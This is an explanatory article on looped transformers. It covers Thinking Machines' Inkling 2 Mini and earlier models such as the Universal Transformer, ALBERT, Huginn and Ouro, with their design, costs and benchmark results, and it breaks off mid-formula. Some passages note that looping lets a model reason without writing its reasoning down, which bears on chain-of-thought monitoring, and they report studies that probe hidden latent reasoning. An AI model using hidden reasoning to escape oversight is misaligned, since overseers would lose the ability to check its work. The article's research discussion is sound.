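# Looped middle layers in Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini

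## What was released, and what it means to run layers more than once

Inkling 2 Mini is a language model that Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's AI company, released on 20 November 2026. It has 26.4 billion weights (the numbers that training sets) and takes up about 20 gigabytes of memory, according to the lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), so it is small enough for a well-equipped laptop. The weights are open, meaning that anyone can download them. *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the licence is Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification, and that the model accepts text and images and can work with up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Unusually, the model runs its middle layers three times for every token. The lab claims that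 this gets more reasoning out of each token, so that the model reaches the right answer in fewer tokens.

Inkling 2 Mini is far smaller than its predecessors. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced a model of 975 billion weights in July, and the lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) followed on 5 November with one of 594 billion. Inkling 2 Mini is also the lab's first looped transformer, according to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*, a directory entry that summarises the lab's model card. A looped transformer, which some researchers call a recurrent-depth model, runs some or all of its layers more than once per token, with the same weights each time. Together with Inkling 2 Mini, the lab released a research version, tml-d24-varloop-research (below, the variable-loop model), whose users can change the number of repeats at run time.

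### One token through an ordinary transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a transformer assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It should give "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject is "keys" and not the nearer word "cabinet".

The model first looks up each token in the embedding, a table that holds one list of numbers for each vocabulary entry. The token's list, usually thousands of numbers long, is its first hidden state. Each layer then updates the hidden state.

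A layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from other tokens. The layer multiplies the hidden state of "cabinet" by three matrices of weights to get three shorter lists, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses them to average the tokens' values. Then it multiplies the average by one more matrix and adds the result to the hidden state. If the query from "cabinet" matches the key from "keys", attention can add the information that the subject is plural to the hidden state of "cabinet", where the model needs it.

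The second part, the feed-forward block, handles each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every number, multiplies by a second matrix, and again adds the result to the state. The next layer repeats both parts with its own weights. After the last layer, the model scores the hidden state of "cabinet" against every entry in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and passes it through the embedding to start the next step.

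A token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows. Software therefore keeps them in memory, in a store called the KV cache, rather than recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with every token and with every layer that adds to it, and in a long conversation it can take up a large part of a machine's memory.

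Inkling 2 Mini uses a Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) design, which is common in recent models. Each layer has many sub-networks, called experts, in place of the usual single feed-forward block. A router scores the experts for each token, runs the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. According to TrustList's summary of the model card, Inkling 2 Mini's routers choose 8 of 128 experts. The model stores 26.4 billion weights, but the lab says only 3.4 billion are active parameters, meaning the distinct weights that process any one token. That is about an eighth of the total, more than the sixteenth that 8 of 128 would suggest, because attention has no experts to skip and uses all its weights on every token.

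### The same layers again

In an ordinary stack, a token meets a different function at every level. Call the first three layers F1, F2 and F3. The model computes F1 of the hidden state, hands the result to F2 and then to F3, and if those are all the layers it has, the computation is over. A looped transformer applies one function repeatedly:

h(t+1) = F(h(t))

Here h is the hidden state, t counts the repeats, and F is the repeated layer or block of layers, which has the same weights every time. One run through F is called a pass. In Inkling 2 Mini, F is the middle 12 of the model's 24 layers, so with three passes a token goes through 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layer runs, a total called the model's effective depth.

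Some looped designs repeat all of the model's layers. In the notation of *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, an ordinary model is lmhead ∘ M^L ∘ emb. Read from right to left, this is the embedding, then L layers in sequence, then the output step that produces the probabilities. The looped version runs the whole of M^L t times, but runs the embedding and output step only once. Inkling 2 Mini also has some ordinary layers before and after its loop that run only once.

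Applying a function repeatedly can bring a number closer to a fixed point, a value that the function returns unchanged. For example, let F(h) = 0.5h + 1 and start from h = 0. The first four passes give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The fixed point is 2, and each pass halves the remaining distance to it. Most of the movement therefore happens early. The first three passes cover seven eighths of the distance from 0 to 2, and the next three cover only another 11% of it.

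Starting from 10 also leads to 2, by way of 6, 4 and 3. After enough passes, the result no longer depends on the starting point. That would be useless in a language model, whose output has to depend on its input. Adding the input back in on every pass fixes this. If F(h) = 0.5h + x, where x comes from the input, the fixed point is 2x, so different inputs lead to different results. Some looped language models do something similar. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the token's embedding back in on every pass, as one of its measures for keeping the repeated computation stable.

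A loop does not have to settle. Starting from h = 1, repeating F(h) = 2h + 1 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps growing, while repeating F(h) = 1 − h alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A real block acts on thousands of numbers at once, and attention mixes in other tokens on every pass. Repeating such a block does not guarantee convergence either. A designer who uses three passes may not be aiming for convergence, since the passes may be useful long before the state stops changing.

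Looping is a restriction on an ordinary stack of layers. Running a layer or block three times is equivalent to stacking three copies with identical weights, but most stacks can't be written as loops because their layers differ. A looped model therefore can't compute anything that a suitably trained ordinary model of the same effective depth couldn't, so the case for looping has to rest on what it saves.

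### What looping saves, and what it costs

Looping reduces the number of weights that must be stored. If Inkling 2 Mini's layers are all about the same size, a conventional model with 48 separate layers of that size would hold around 50 billion weights, nearly twice as many, and would fill nearly 40 gigabytes at the same precision. It would not fit on an Apple computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, which the lab lists as sufficient for Inkling 2 Mini, according to TrustList. Hugging Face's launch post, *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026), calls the 26 billion stored weights "physical" to distinguish them from the larger model that the loop imitates. Thinking Machines Lab notes that looping does not increase how many facts the weights can hold, since knowledge depends mostly on the total number of weights.

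Each pass through the looped layers takes as much computation as the one before. Local Model Watch's *「TML-d24-varloop-research-GGUF」VLMモデル* (2026), from a Japanese site that tracks models for home hardware, says the research model's card lists 3.4 billion active parameters for one pass and about 1.0 billion more for each additional pass. Two extra passes bring the total to 5.4 billion. The lab gives the same figure for Inkling 2 Mini's weight activations per token, which count active parameters again each time they are reused.

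The names for these quantities vary. The lab's comparison table lists 5.4 billion "activated" parameters, and Artificial Analysis calls the same figure the active count. Artificial Analysis puts the unique weights per text token at 3.1 billion, slightly below the lab's 3.4 billion. The unique-weight count is the number of different weights a token uses, while the active count is the better guide to how much arithmetic the token needs.

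Repeating layers also adds traffic between memory and processor. When a model writes for a single user, fetching weights from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. The repeated block is too big to stay in the processor's small on-chip memory between passes, so the machine has to fetch it again for each pass. The lab's speed estimates include these repeated reads and are based on two-byte weights and a machine that moves 614 gigabytes a second. At 5.4 billion weight activations per token, that machine reads 10.8 gigabytes per token and can produce at most about 57 tokens a second. Reading 3.4 billion weights once per token would allow about 90. The released file stores most weights in four bits, so the actual traffic is lighter, but the repeats still add to it.

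The KV cache may grow too. The hidden state changes from pass to pass, so the keys and values that a layer computes from it also change. If a model with Inkling 2 Mini's layer counts kept a separate set for each pass, it would store 48 sets per token, twice as many as an unlooped 24-layer model. Sharing one set across a layer's passes avoids this growth but risks losing some of what the later passes computed.

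Looping can still lower the total cost if it shortens the model's output enough. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) reports the lab's own comparison, in which a version without loops cost 7.5% less to train but needed 140% more computation at run time to match the looped one.

### Two ways to lengthen a computation

A prompt might describe ten handovers of a parcel in scrambled order (Ana gave it to Ben, Ben gave it to Chloe, and so on) and ask who has it at the end. Working out each step requires the result of the one before it. Each layer of a transformer can build only on what the layers below it have produced, so a 24-layer transformer can chain at most 24 layer runs before its next token.

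A longer prompt does not lengthen that chain. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. Layer 10, for example, uses the earlier tokens' hidden states as they enter layer 10 and has no access to layer 20's output.

A model can get around this limit by writing. If it writes "Chloe has it now", those words go back in at the embedding, and a result that took all 24 layers to reach becomes an input to layer 1. Each token lengthens the longest possible chain by 24 layer runs, so a hundred tokens allow a chain of about 2,400. This is much of the reason that a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, helps with problems that have many dependent steps. Writing a CoT is the usual way to give a transformer more serial computation than its layers provide.

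A token carries much less information than the hidden state that produced it, though. If the vocabulary has 131,072 entries, a token conveys at most 17 bits, while the hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers. The KV cache preserves more of that state, but only for use at the same layer or above. Information can return to the bottom of the stack only through the written token.

Each extra pass through the repeated layers lengthens the chain without making the model choose a word in between. The hidden state goes directly from the last repeated layer back into the first, at full width. With an effective depth of 48, a hundred written tokens allow a chain of 4,800 layer runs, twice what the same 24 layers would give without the loop. This figure is an upper bound on the chain's length, not a measure of reasoning. The extra runs help only if training has produced weights that do something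 useful on the second and third passes.

Extra passes also differ from extra tokens. A written token stays in the context, where all later tokens can attend to it, and a model can keep writing for as long as a problem requires. Inkling 2 Mini makes three passes per token, whether the token is a comma or part of the hardest step of a proof. A person can also read what a model writes, though the text never shows all of a transformer's work. Even an ordinary transformer does a great deal of computing between tokens, and a looped one does more. Thinking Machines Lab says in its announcement, "Looping allows the model to reason longer without writing its reasoning down", which matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its chain of thought.

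## 2018 to 2024: the first transformers that reused their layers

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) described one of the earliest looped transformers. The model repeats a single block and can stop after a different number of passes for each token, whereas Inkling 2 Mini always makes three. The researchers wanted to fix ordinary transformers' frequent failures at simple tasks, such as copying strings longer than those in their training data. They blamed the fixed stack of distinct layers, which doesn't encourage a model to learn one step and repeat it.

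Recurrent neural networks, the older standard for text, do have that tendency. They apply the same weights at each step, but they read one token at a time, which makes them slow to train. The Universal Transformer repeats its weights through the depth of the network instead of along the text. It updates all tokens in parallel with a block made of one attention step and one feed-forward step, then applies the same block again. Before each pass, it adds a signal encoding the token's position and the pass number to each hidden state, so the block can behave differently in early and late passes.

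### A halting rule for each token

The rule for stopping came from Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. In the Universal Transformer it works as follows:

1. At the start of a pass, a small extra layer turns each token's hidden state into a halting value between 0 and 1.
2. The software adds this value to the token's running total. If the total stays within a threshold just below 1 (Graves used 0.99), the token will go on to another pass, and the halting value becomes the weight of the current pass.
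3. If the total exceeds the threshold, the current pass is the token's last. Its weight is the remainder, meaning whatever brings the weights to exactly 1.
4. From then on the model copies the token's state forward unchanged, until every token has halted or the model reaches a maximum number of passes.

If a token's halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the total goes from 0.3 to 0.8 to 1.2, so the token stops at the third pass, and the three passes get weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Graves's network outputs the average of the three states with those weights. The code Dehghani and colleagues published differs slightly, blending each pass's new state into a running result using that pass's weight. Unlike a random choice to stop or go on, blending keeps the output a smooth function of the halting values, so ordinary training can adjust them.

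Without a penalty for extra steps, a network tends to use as many as it is allowed. Graves therefore added a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the number of steps plus the remainder (3.2 in the example). The experimenter has to set the size of the penalty by hand, and Graves found that the results depended heavily on it. In one test, a network had to tell whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. Without adaptive halting, it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With halting and a small enough penalty, the average error fell below 5%. On Wikipedia text, though, halting brought no large gain. *PonderNet* (2021) later revised the rule so that training averages the losses of the different steps instead of their states.

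The Universal Transformer beat the ordinary one on every kind of task that Dehghani and colleagues tried:

| Task and measure | Ordinary transformer | Universal Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| bAbI, questions about short stories: average error | 22.1% | 0.29% (with halting) |
| Verb agreement with five distracting nouns: accuracy | 88.3% | 90.7% (with halting) |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage: accuracy | 0% | 19% (with halting) |
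| Copying 400 digits after training on 40: whole strings correct | 3% | 35% |
| English to German translation: BLEU score | 28.0 | 28.9 (without halting) |

The bAbI figure comes from the best of ten training runs; the average was 1.12%, still far ahead. On bAbI the average number of passes per token also rose with difficulty, from 2.3 when the answer depended on one fact to 3.8 when it depended on three. On LAMBADA the halting model averaged 8.2 passes, so Dehghani and colleagues also trained versions with a fixed eight or nine. Those reached 18% and 17%, which suggests that the gain from halting did not come simply from making more passes. But halting made translation slightly worse, and these were small models tested on mostly narrow tasks. Even the Universal Transformer got only 2% of 400-digit additions completely right.

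### Sharing layers to save memory

In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) had the more practical aim of shrinking models, which were outgrowing the memory of the chips that trained them. They started from BERT, Google's model for tasks such as answering questions about a passage, and replaced its stack with one layer that runs 12 or 24 times, with no halting. At the same depth and width as BERT's large version, ALBERT has 18 million weights instead of 334 million. Part of the reduction comes from a more compact embedding table.

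This small ALBERT averaged 82.4 over five benchmarks, against 85.2 for the large BERT. When two 12-layer models differed only in whether their layers shared weights, the shared one scored 1.5 points lower. Nearly all of that drop came from sharing the feed-forward weights, and sharing only the attention weights did not lower the score.

To overtake BERT, Lan and colleagues made the shared layer four times as wide. The new model had 235 million weights and scored 88.7, but it processed training data at about a third of BERT's speed. It still led by 1.5 points when both models trained for about the same number of hours. Running the wide layer 24 times instead of 12 gave similar results, so the improvement came from the width, not extra passes.

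Even when layers share weights, training still uses a lot of memory because it normally stores the intermediate results of every layer run. It uses these results when it works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. A layer that runs 24 times produces 24 sets of them. In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) avoided storing them by solving directly for the loop's fixed point.

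In the earlier example, F(h) = 0.5h + x, repeated passes gradually approach 2x, but solving 0.5h + x = h gives 2x directly. A deep equilibrium model applies the same idea to a whole transformer block. It uses Broyden's method, a standard numerical technique for solving equations, to search for a state that the block returns unchanged. The backward step needs only the block's behaviour at that state, so the intermediate states don't have to be stored. In the example, F has a slope of 0.5 in h, and 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 is the rate at which the solution 2x changes with x.

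On WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million words, the equilibrium version of a 16-layer transformer reached a perplexity of 24.2, against 24.3 for the original. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) It needed 2.7 gigabytes of training memory instead of 8.5, and across Bai and colleagues' experiments the method cut memory use by up to 88%. But the equilibrium model was slower, taking 2.8 times as long to train and 1.8 times as long to run as an 18-layer transformer. The method also requires a stable state to exist. Lan and colleagues looked for one in ALBERT and saw the states oscillate instead.

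### A loop as a computer

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) studied what a looped transformer can compute in principle. Earlier methods for writing an algorithm into a transformer's weights typically needed more layers for longer programs. Giannou and colleagues built a transformer whose depth stays fixed however long the program is. They set every weight by hand instead of training the model.

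The program is part of the input. Some columns of the input hold commands, some serve as memory, and some form a scratchpad. Each column includes its own address in binary, and the scratchpad stores a program counter, which is the address of the next command.

One pass carries out one instruction, SUBLEQ, which names three addresses a, b and c. It subtracts the number at a from the number at b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to the instruction at c. Otherwise, it continues to the next instruction. With 3 at a and 5 at b, the first run stores 2 at b and continues, and a second run would store −1 and jump. A machine with only this instruction can run any computer program if it has enough memory.

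Nine layers are enough to execute a command. The first uses attention to copy the current command into the scratchpad. The query is the address in the program counter, the keys are the addresses of the columns, and a very sharp softmax (the function that turns scores into proportions) suppresses every column whose address does not match. The next layer fetches the two numbers in the same way. Feed-forward blocks subtract them in binary, attention writes the result back to b, and further feed-forward blocks check the result's sign and update the program counter. The last layer rounds away the small errors that the softmax leaves. A program ends with a command that jumps to itself and changes nothing, which puts the loop at a fixed point.

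Giannou and colleagues also designed versions that replace subtraction with other functions. With at most 13 layers, these can approximate the inverse of a matrix or train a small neural network. Each instruction the program executes still takes one pass through the layers. Giannou and colleagues set the weights by hand, so the construction proves only that suitable weights exist. They warn that it has nothing in common with how real language models learn.

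### Learning to fit data

*Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ordinary training can find weights that make good use of a loop. Each model saw example inputs and outputs of a hidden function and had to predict the output for a new input. In the main task the function was linear, with 20 unknown coefficients and 40 examples to infer them from. An exact formula gives the answer, but it requires inverting a matrix, which is hard for a transformer to learn. Gradient descent, which improves a guess by many small corrections, needs only multiplication and repeats the same step, so it suits a loop.

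The looped model had a single layer and 0.79 million weights, while the ordinary transformer had 12 layers and 9.48 million. The looped model added the original examples back in before every pass. Without this, its error climbed soon after it exceeded the number of passes used in training. Training scored only the later passes (the last 15 of 20 in the linear task), which saved memory and avoided penalizing errors in the early ones.

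The looped model matched the ordinary one on linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks, and it came close to the exact solution on linear functions. It did better than the ordinary model on linear functions with only a few non-zero coefficients, where its error after 40 examples was 0.0006, compared with 0.0017 for the ordinary model.

The looped model saved weights but not computation. Yang and colleagues found that the single layer needed about 20 passes to equal an ordinary transformer of 8 layers, and that a loop trained with 12 passes could not match the 12-layer model. It also did worse than the ordinary transformer when the test inputs were three times as large as those in training, so it had not learned a general method. Later theory supports the comparison with gradient descent, at least for linear problems. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a proof by Gatmiry and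 colleagues that each pass through the trained block carries out one step of a form of gradient descent.

### Why looping stayed at the margin

Large language models kept using separate layers through these years. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that transformers with reused layers did slightly better than those with separate layers for a given number of weights, but slightly worse for a given amount of computation. Reusing layers was therefore a disadvantage for developers who could use more weights instead.

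*MoEUT* (Csordás, Irie and colleagues, 2024) explains that the trade gets worse if a looped model has to store as many weights as an ordinary one. If a model has 12 layers of 10 million weights each, replacing them with one shared layer cuts the total from 120 million weights to 10 million, with the same computation per token. Enlarging the shared layer to 120 million weights restores the total, but the model then uses every weight 12 times per token, for 1.44 billion uses instead of 120 million.

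Extra passes do not make up for missing weights when a task depends on stored facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, which introduced the Ouro models in 2025, reports that models with 1 to 40 million weights memorised about two bits of information per weight, whether they made one pass or four. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compared larger models trained with equal amounts of computation, and the unlooped ones recalled facts best at every amount tested.

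Looped models were also hard to train. The hidden state tends to grow with depth as layers add to it, so later layers need larger outputs to have the same effect. Separate layers can each learn a suitable scale, but a shared layer has to work with both a small early state and a large late one. With many passes, the hidden state can grow uncontrollably. In an experiment in *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026), a standard looped model with 12 passes soon stopped improving while its hidden state continued to grow. With nine passes it kept learning, but for most of the run it did worse than with six. Several groups proposed fixes in 2026.

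Csordás and colleagues tried to solve both problems in 2024. They used a Mixture-of-Experts design to add weights to the shared layers without a proportional increase in computation. They also repeated groups of two to four different layers instead of a single layer, and changed the normalisation (the rescaling of hidden states inside a layer) so that a layer's output grows in proportion to its input. Their models slightly outperformed ordinary transformers with the same number of weights while using less computation, but the team only had the resources to test models with up to a billion weights. Larger looped language models, Huginn and Ouro, followed in 2025.

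## 2025: language models trained to loop

Among earlier models, Huginn has the layout closest to Inkling 2 Mini's. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe Huginn as the first recurrent-depth language model of its size. It has 3.5 billion weights, and they trained it on about 800 billion tokens, with a large share of code and mathematics.

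Its eight layers fall into three groups. The first two, the prelude, run once. The next four, the core, run as many times as the user chooses. The last two, the coda, run once and produce the next-token probabilities. With 32 passes through the core, the effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues chose this arrangement because studies of ordinary transformers had found that the first and last layers behave differently from the rest, while the middle ones are largely interchangeable.

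### Why the input goes in again at every pass

Huginn computes its output in four steps:

e = P(x)

s(0) = random numbers

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s(r))

Here x is the text so far, P is the prelude and e is the prelude's output. The core R updates the state s on each of r passes, and the coda C turns the final state into probabilities p. At the start of each pass, a learned matrix merges e and the previous state into one list of the usual width. Adding the two lists worked equally well in small models, but the learned merge worked better in large ones.

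Feeding e in on every pass keeps the result dependent on the text, as adding x did in the earlier example. Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to gradient descent, which needs the data at every step to improve its estimate.

Starting from random numbers trains the core to reach the same result wherever it begins. The researchers also tried giving the core the number of the current pass, as the Universal Transformer does, but those models could not benefit from more passes than were used in training.

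### Training with a random number of passes

Huginn's users choose the number of passes, so the model has to work at many settings. Training therefore used a random number of passes for each small batch of text. The number averaged about 32, but it was usually lower and occasionally much higher. If training had always used 32 passes, the model could have learned a coda that worked only on the 32nd state.

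To save memory in training, Geiping and colleagues worked backwards through only the last eight passes, so 100 passes took no more memory than 10. The loop F(h) = 0.5h + x shows why this can be a good approximation. Each pass halves the effect of everything before it and adds x again, so the result changes with x at a rate of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which approaches 2. The last eight passes account for 1.992 of that. In a real core, the effect of earlier passes may fade more slowly. This method still trains the prelude, because the prelude's output enters each of the eight passes.

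The first two attempts at the full-size model failed. In the first, repeated mixing by attention made the hidden states of all the tokens nearly identical, and learning stalled. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state coming from the previous pass, so it predicted text equally well with one pass or 32. The third run succeeded with extra normalisation in each layer, the learned merge and a lower learning rate. Neither problem had appeared in small models.

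### What Huginn's extra passes bought

Accuracy rose steeply over the first eight passes and then levelled off. These are the percentages of correct answers that Geiping and colleagues report on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives 25%:

| Test | 1 pass | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
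| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 24.1 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

When writing out its reasoning, Huginn solved none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with one pass and 34.8% with 32 passes. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt contained only the question, but kept rising until about 32 passes when the prompt also contained 25 to 50 worked examples.

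The one-pass scores exaggerate the benefit, since the model almost never made so few passes in training. A better comparison is with a model that had the same number of weights but always made one pass. After training on 180 billion tokens, that model solved 1.8% of GSM8K and Huginn solved 9.0%. On SciQ the gap was proportionally smaller, 73.2% to 80.6%. But Huginn had used far more computation by then, and Geiping and colleagues left a comparison at equal computation to future work.

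Their results include a rough substitute. Training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model of 32 billion weights, and they tested one of that size, a version of OLMo 2 also trained on 800 billion tokens. It scored 59.5% on MMLU, against Huginn's 31.4%. On GSM8K with written reasoning, Huginn led by 32.6% to 26.8%. The training texts differed, and Huginn's were weighted towards mathematics, so that lead can't be attributed entirely to the loop. The MMLU gap is too large to dismiss, though. For about the same computation, the ordinary model had nine times as many weights in which to store information from its training texts.

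Results on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, also point to missing facts. Huginn scored 8 points below a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, but the gap shrank to about 4 points when the prompt supplied a relevant fact.

### Depth for reasoning, weights for facts

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, studied this difference with tighter controls. They looped a block of k layers L times and compared it with an ordinary k-layer model, which has the same number of weights, and an ordinary model with k × L layers, which does the same amount of computation.

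In one experiment, the models had to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. An ordinary 12-layer model got every 32-number sum right. A single layer looped 12 times got 99.6% right with a twelfth of the layer weights, and the same layer run once got none right. Addition evidently takes many steps, but a model can use the same weights for each step.

The team then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of general text. The largest had 24 layers and about a billion weights. The table gives average scores on four groups of tasks. Closed-book questions test facts learned in training, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The reasoning primitives are tiny puzzles, such as finding d when a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b.

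| Model | Layer runs | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 24 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 separate layers | 12 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, all run twice | 24 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, middle 4 run four times | 24 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 4 layers, all run six times | 24 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

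Halving the number of layers from 24 to 12 lowered the model's closed-book score, and running the 12 layers twice recovered about a third of the loss. The looped model beat the 24-layer model on mathematics and the reasoning primitives. A model that ran four layers six times scored far below the 24-layer model on facts but still beat it on the primitives.

The model closest to Inkling 2 Mini's layout, with a repeated middle, fits the pattern less well. It nearly matched the 24-layer model on closed-book questions and did slightly worse on word problems. Saunshi and colleagues thought this version might be more practical than the fully looped model, because its gains were more even and it predicted text better.

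Adding loops kept raising accuracy, roughly with the logarithm of the effective depth, so each doubling of the depth added about the same number of points. On the reasoning primitives, extra loops helped slightly more than extra layers with their own weights.

A model can get some of the benefit without strict looping. The team trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed each group of four layers to resemble the next. The penalty raised its score on word problems from 29.3 to 36.4 and its closed-book score slightly. Such a model saves no memory, but the result suggests that repetition itself helps models learn reusable procedures.

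### Passes in place of written steps

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that loops can in principle replace a written chain of thought. Take any transformer that reads an input of fixed length and writes m tokens of reasoning. A looped transformer with a few more layers and a somewhat wider hidden state can produce the same output after m passes, without writing anything. It needs m blank tokens after the input, which it fills in one by one:

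1. A counter in the hidden state tracks the current pass and protects the positions that the model has already filled.
2. Attention copies the result at the last filled position to the next one.
3. Feed-forward blocks imitate the choice of a token and its trip back through the embedding.

This construction uses one pass for each written token, so three passes would replace only three tokens. Some problems need fewer passes. Another proof shows that a single looped layer can track a series of n shuffles, such as swaps of cups on a table, in about log₂ n passes. The layer can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about ten passes for a thousand swaps. Both proofs show only that suitable weights exist.

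Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for reasoning steps that Huginn doesn't write out and found little sign of them. They told the model to give only the final answer to problems like 2 × 3 + 1. If it worked step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should become a likely token in an early pass and the answer, 7, in a later one. For 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, they converted the hidden states into token scores and tracked both numbers through 16 passes. Both numbers became likely together in the first few passes, and the answer was usually the more likely of the two. In most cases the intermediate result briefly overtook it around the sixth pass, which might be a sign of rechecking. They caution that their method could miss reasoning in a less readable form.

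Their accuracy test did not depend on reading hidden states. Without written reasoning, Huginn solved 3.1% of GSM8K with 4 passes and 4.9% with 32, and more passes, up to 256, brought no further gain. With written reasoning, it solved 24.9% by the same strict marking. Huginn's large gains on GSM8K therefore came from combining extra passes with written reasoning. The extra passes seem to have improved the written steps but did not come close to replacing them.

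### Ouro

In October 2025, a team from ByteDance and several universities released Ouro, a family of looped models trained on nearly ten times as much text as Huginn. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* describes two sizes, 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers and 2.6 billion in 48. Both loop the whole stack four times and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Training began with eight passes, but the error spiked repeatedly, so the team cut the number to four after 3 trillion tokens. At that point they also created the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's 24 layers.

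*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* compares the base models with ordinary ones two to three times their size. Alibaba's Qwen3 models were among the strongest of these:

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
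| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

These results show a saving in weights but not in computation, because four passes through 1.4 billion weights take more arithmetic per token than one pass through 4 billion. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, while Ouro's later training stages concentrated on mathematics, code and worked solutions, which may explain part of its lead on MATH500. Versions of Ouro with further training in written reasoning did less well against larger models. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 2.6-billion-weight version scored 50.3% and Qwen3 8B scored 66.7%.

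As in Huginn, the early passes improved scores most. The smaller base model scored 41% on MMLU after one pass, 60% after two, and 67% after both three and four, before slowly declining to 64% after eight. The larger reasoning model was more sensitive to the number of passes. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 3% with one pass to 70% with three, then fell to 65% with four and 39% with eight.

The answers often changed between passes. The team had the smaller model judge whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. The answers from the second and fourth passes matched on only 361 of 1,000 pairs. The researchers take this as evidence that later passes contribute to the answer instead of confirming a decision already made. On this task, an observer who decoded the second pass to predict the model's final answer would usually have been wrong.

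Looping four times would normally make the KV cache four times as large. Ouro needs a separate set of keys and values for each pass while it reads the prompt, but it can keep only the last pass's set while it writes its answer. Doing so lowered its GSM8K score by less than a tenth of a point, whereas keeping only the first pass's set cut the score from 78.9% to 18.7%. Huginn can also reuse cache space by overwriting the entries of earlier passes, with no loss on a test of conversation.

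### Learning when to stop

Huginn can stop looping early without being trained to. A rule ends the loop once two successive passes give nearly the same probabilities for the next token. Stopping early barely affected quality in conversation. Huginn used on average 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on school mathematics.

Ouro learns when to stop looping through a small gate, which turns the hidden state after each pass into a probability of stopping there. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three passes, the chance of stopping at the first is 0.2. The chance of reaching the second and stopping there is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and for the third it is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The fourth and last pass gets the remaining 0.16. At run time, the loop ends when the running total of these chances reaches a threshold set by the user, with no random draw. A threshold of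 0.5 would stop this token after the second pass, where the total is 0.6, and a threshold of 0.9 would use all four passes.

In training, every pass makes its own prediction of the next token. The objective for each token is:

loss = Σ p(t) × ℓ(t) − β × H(p)

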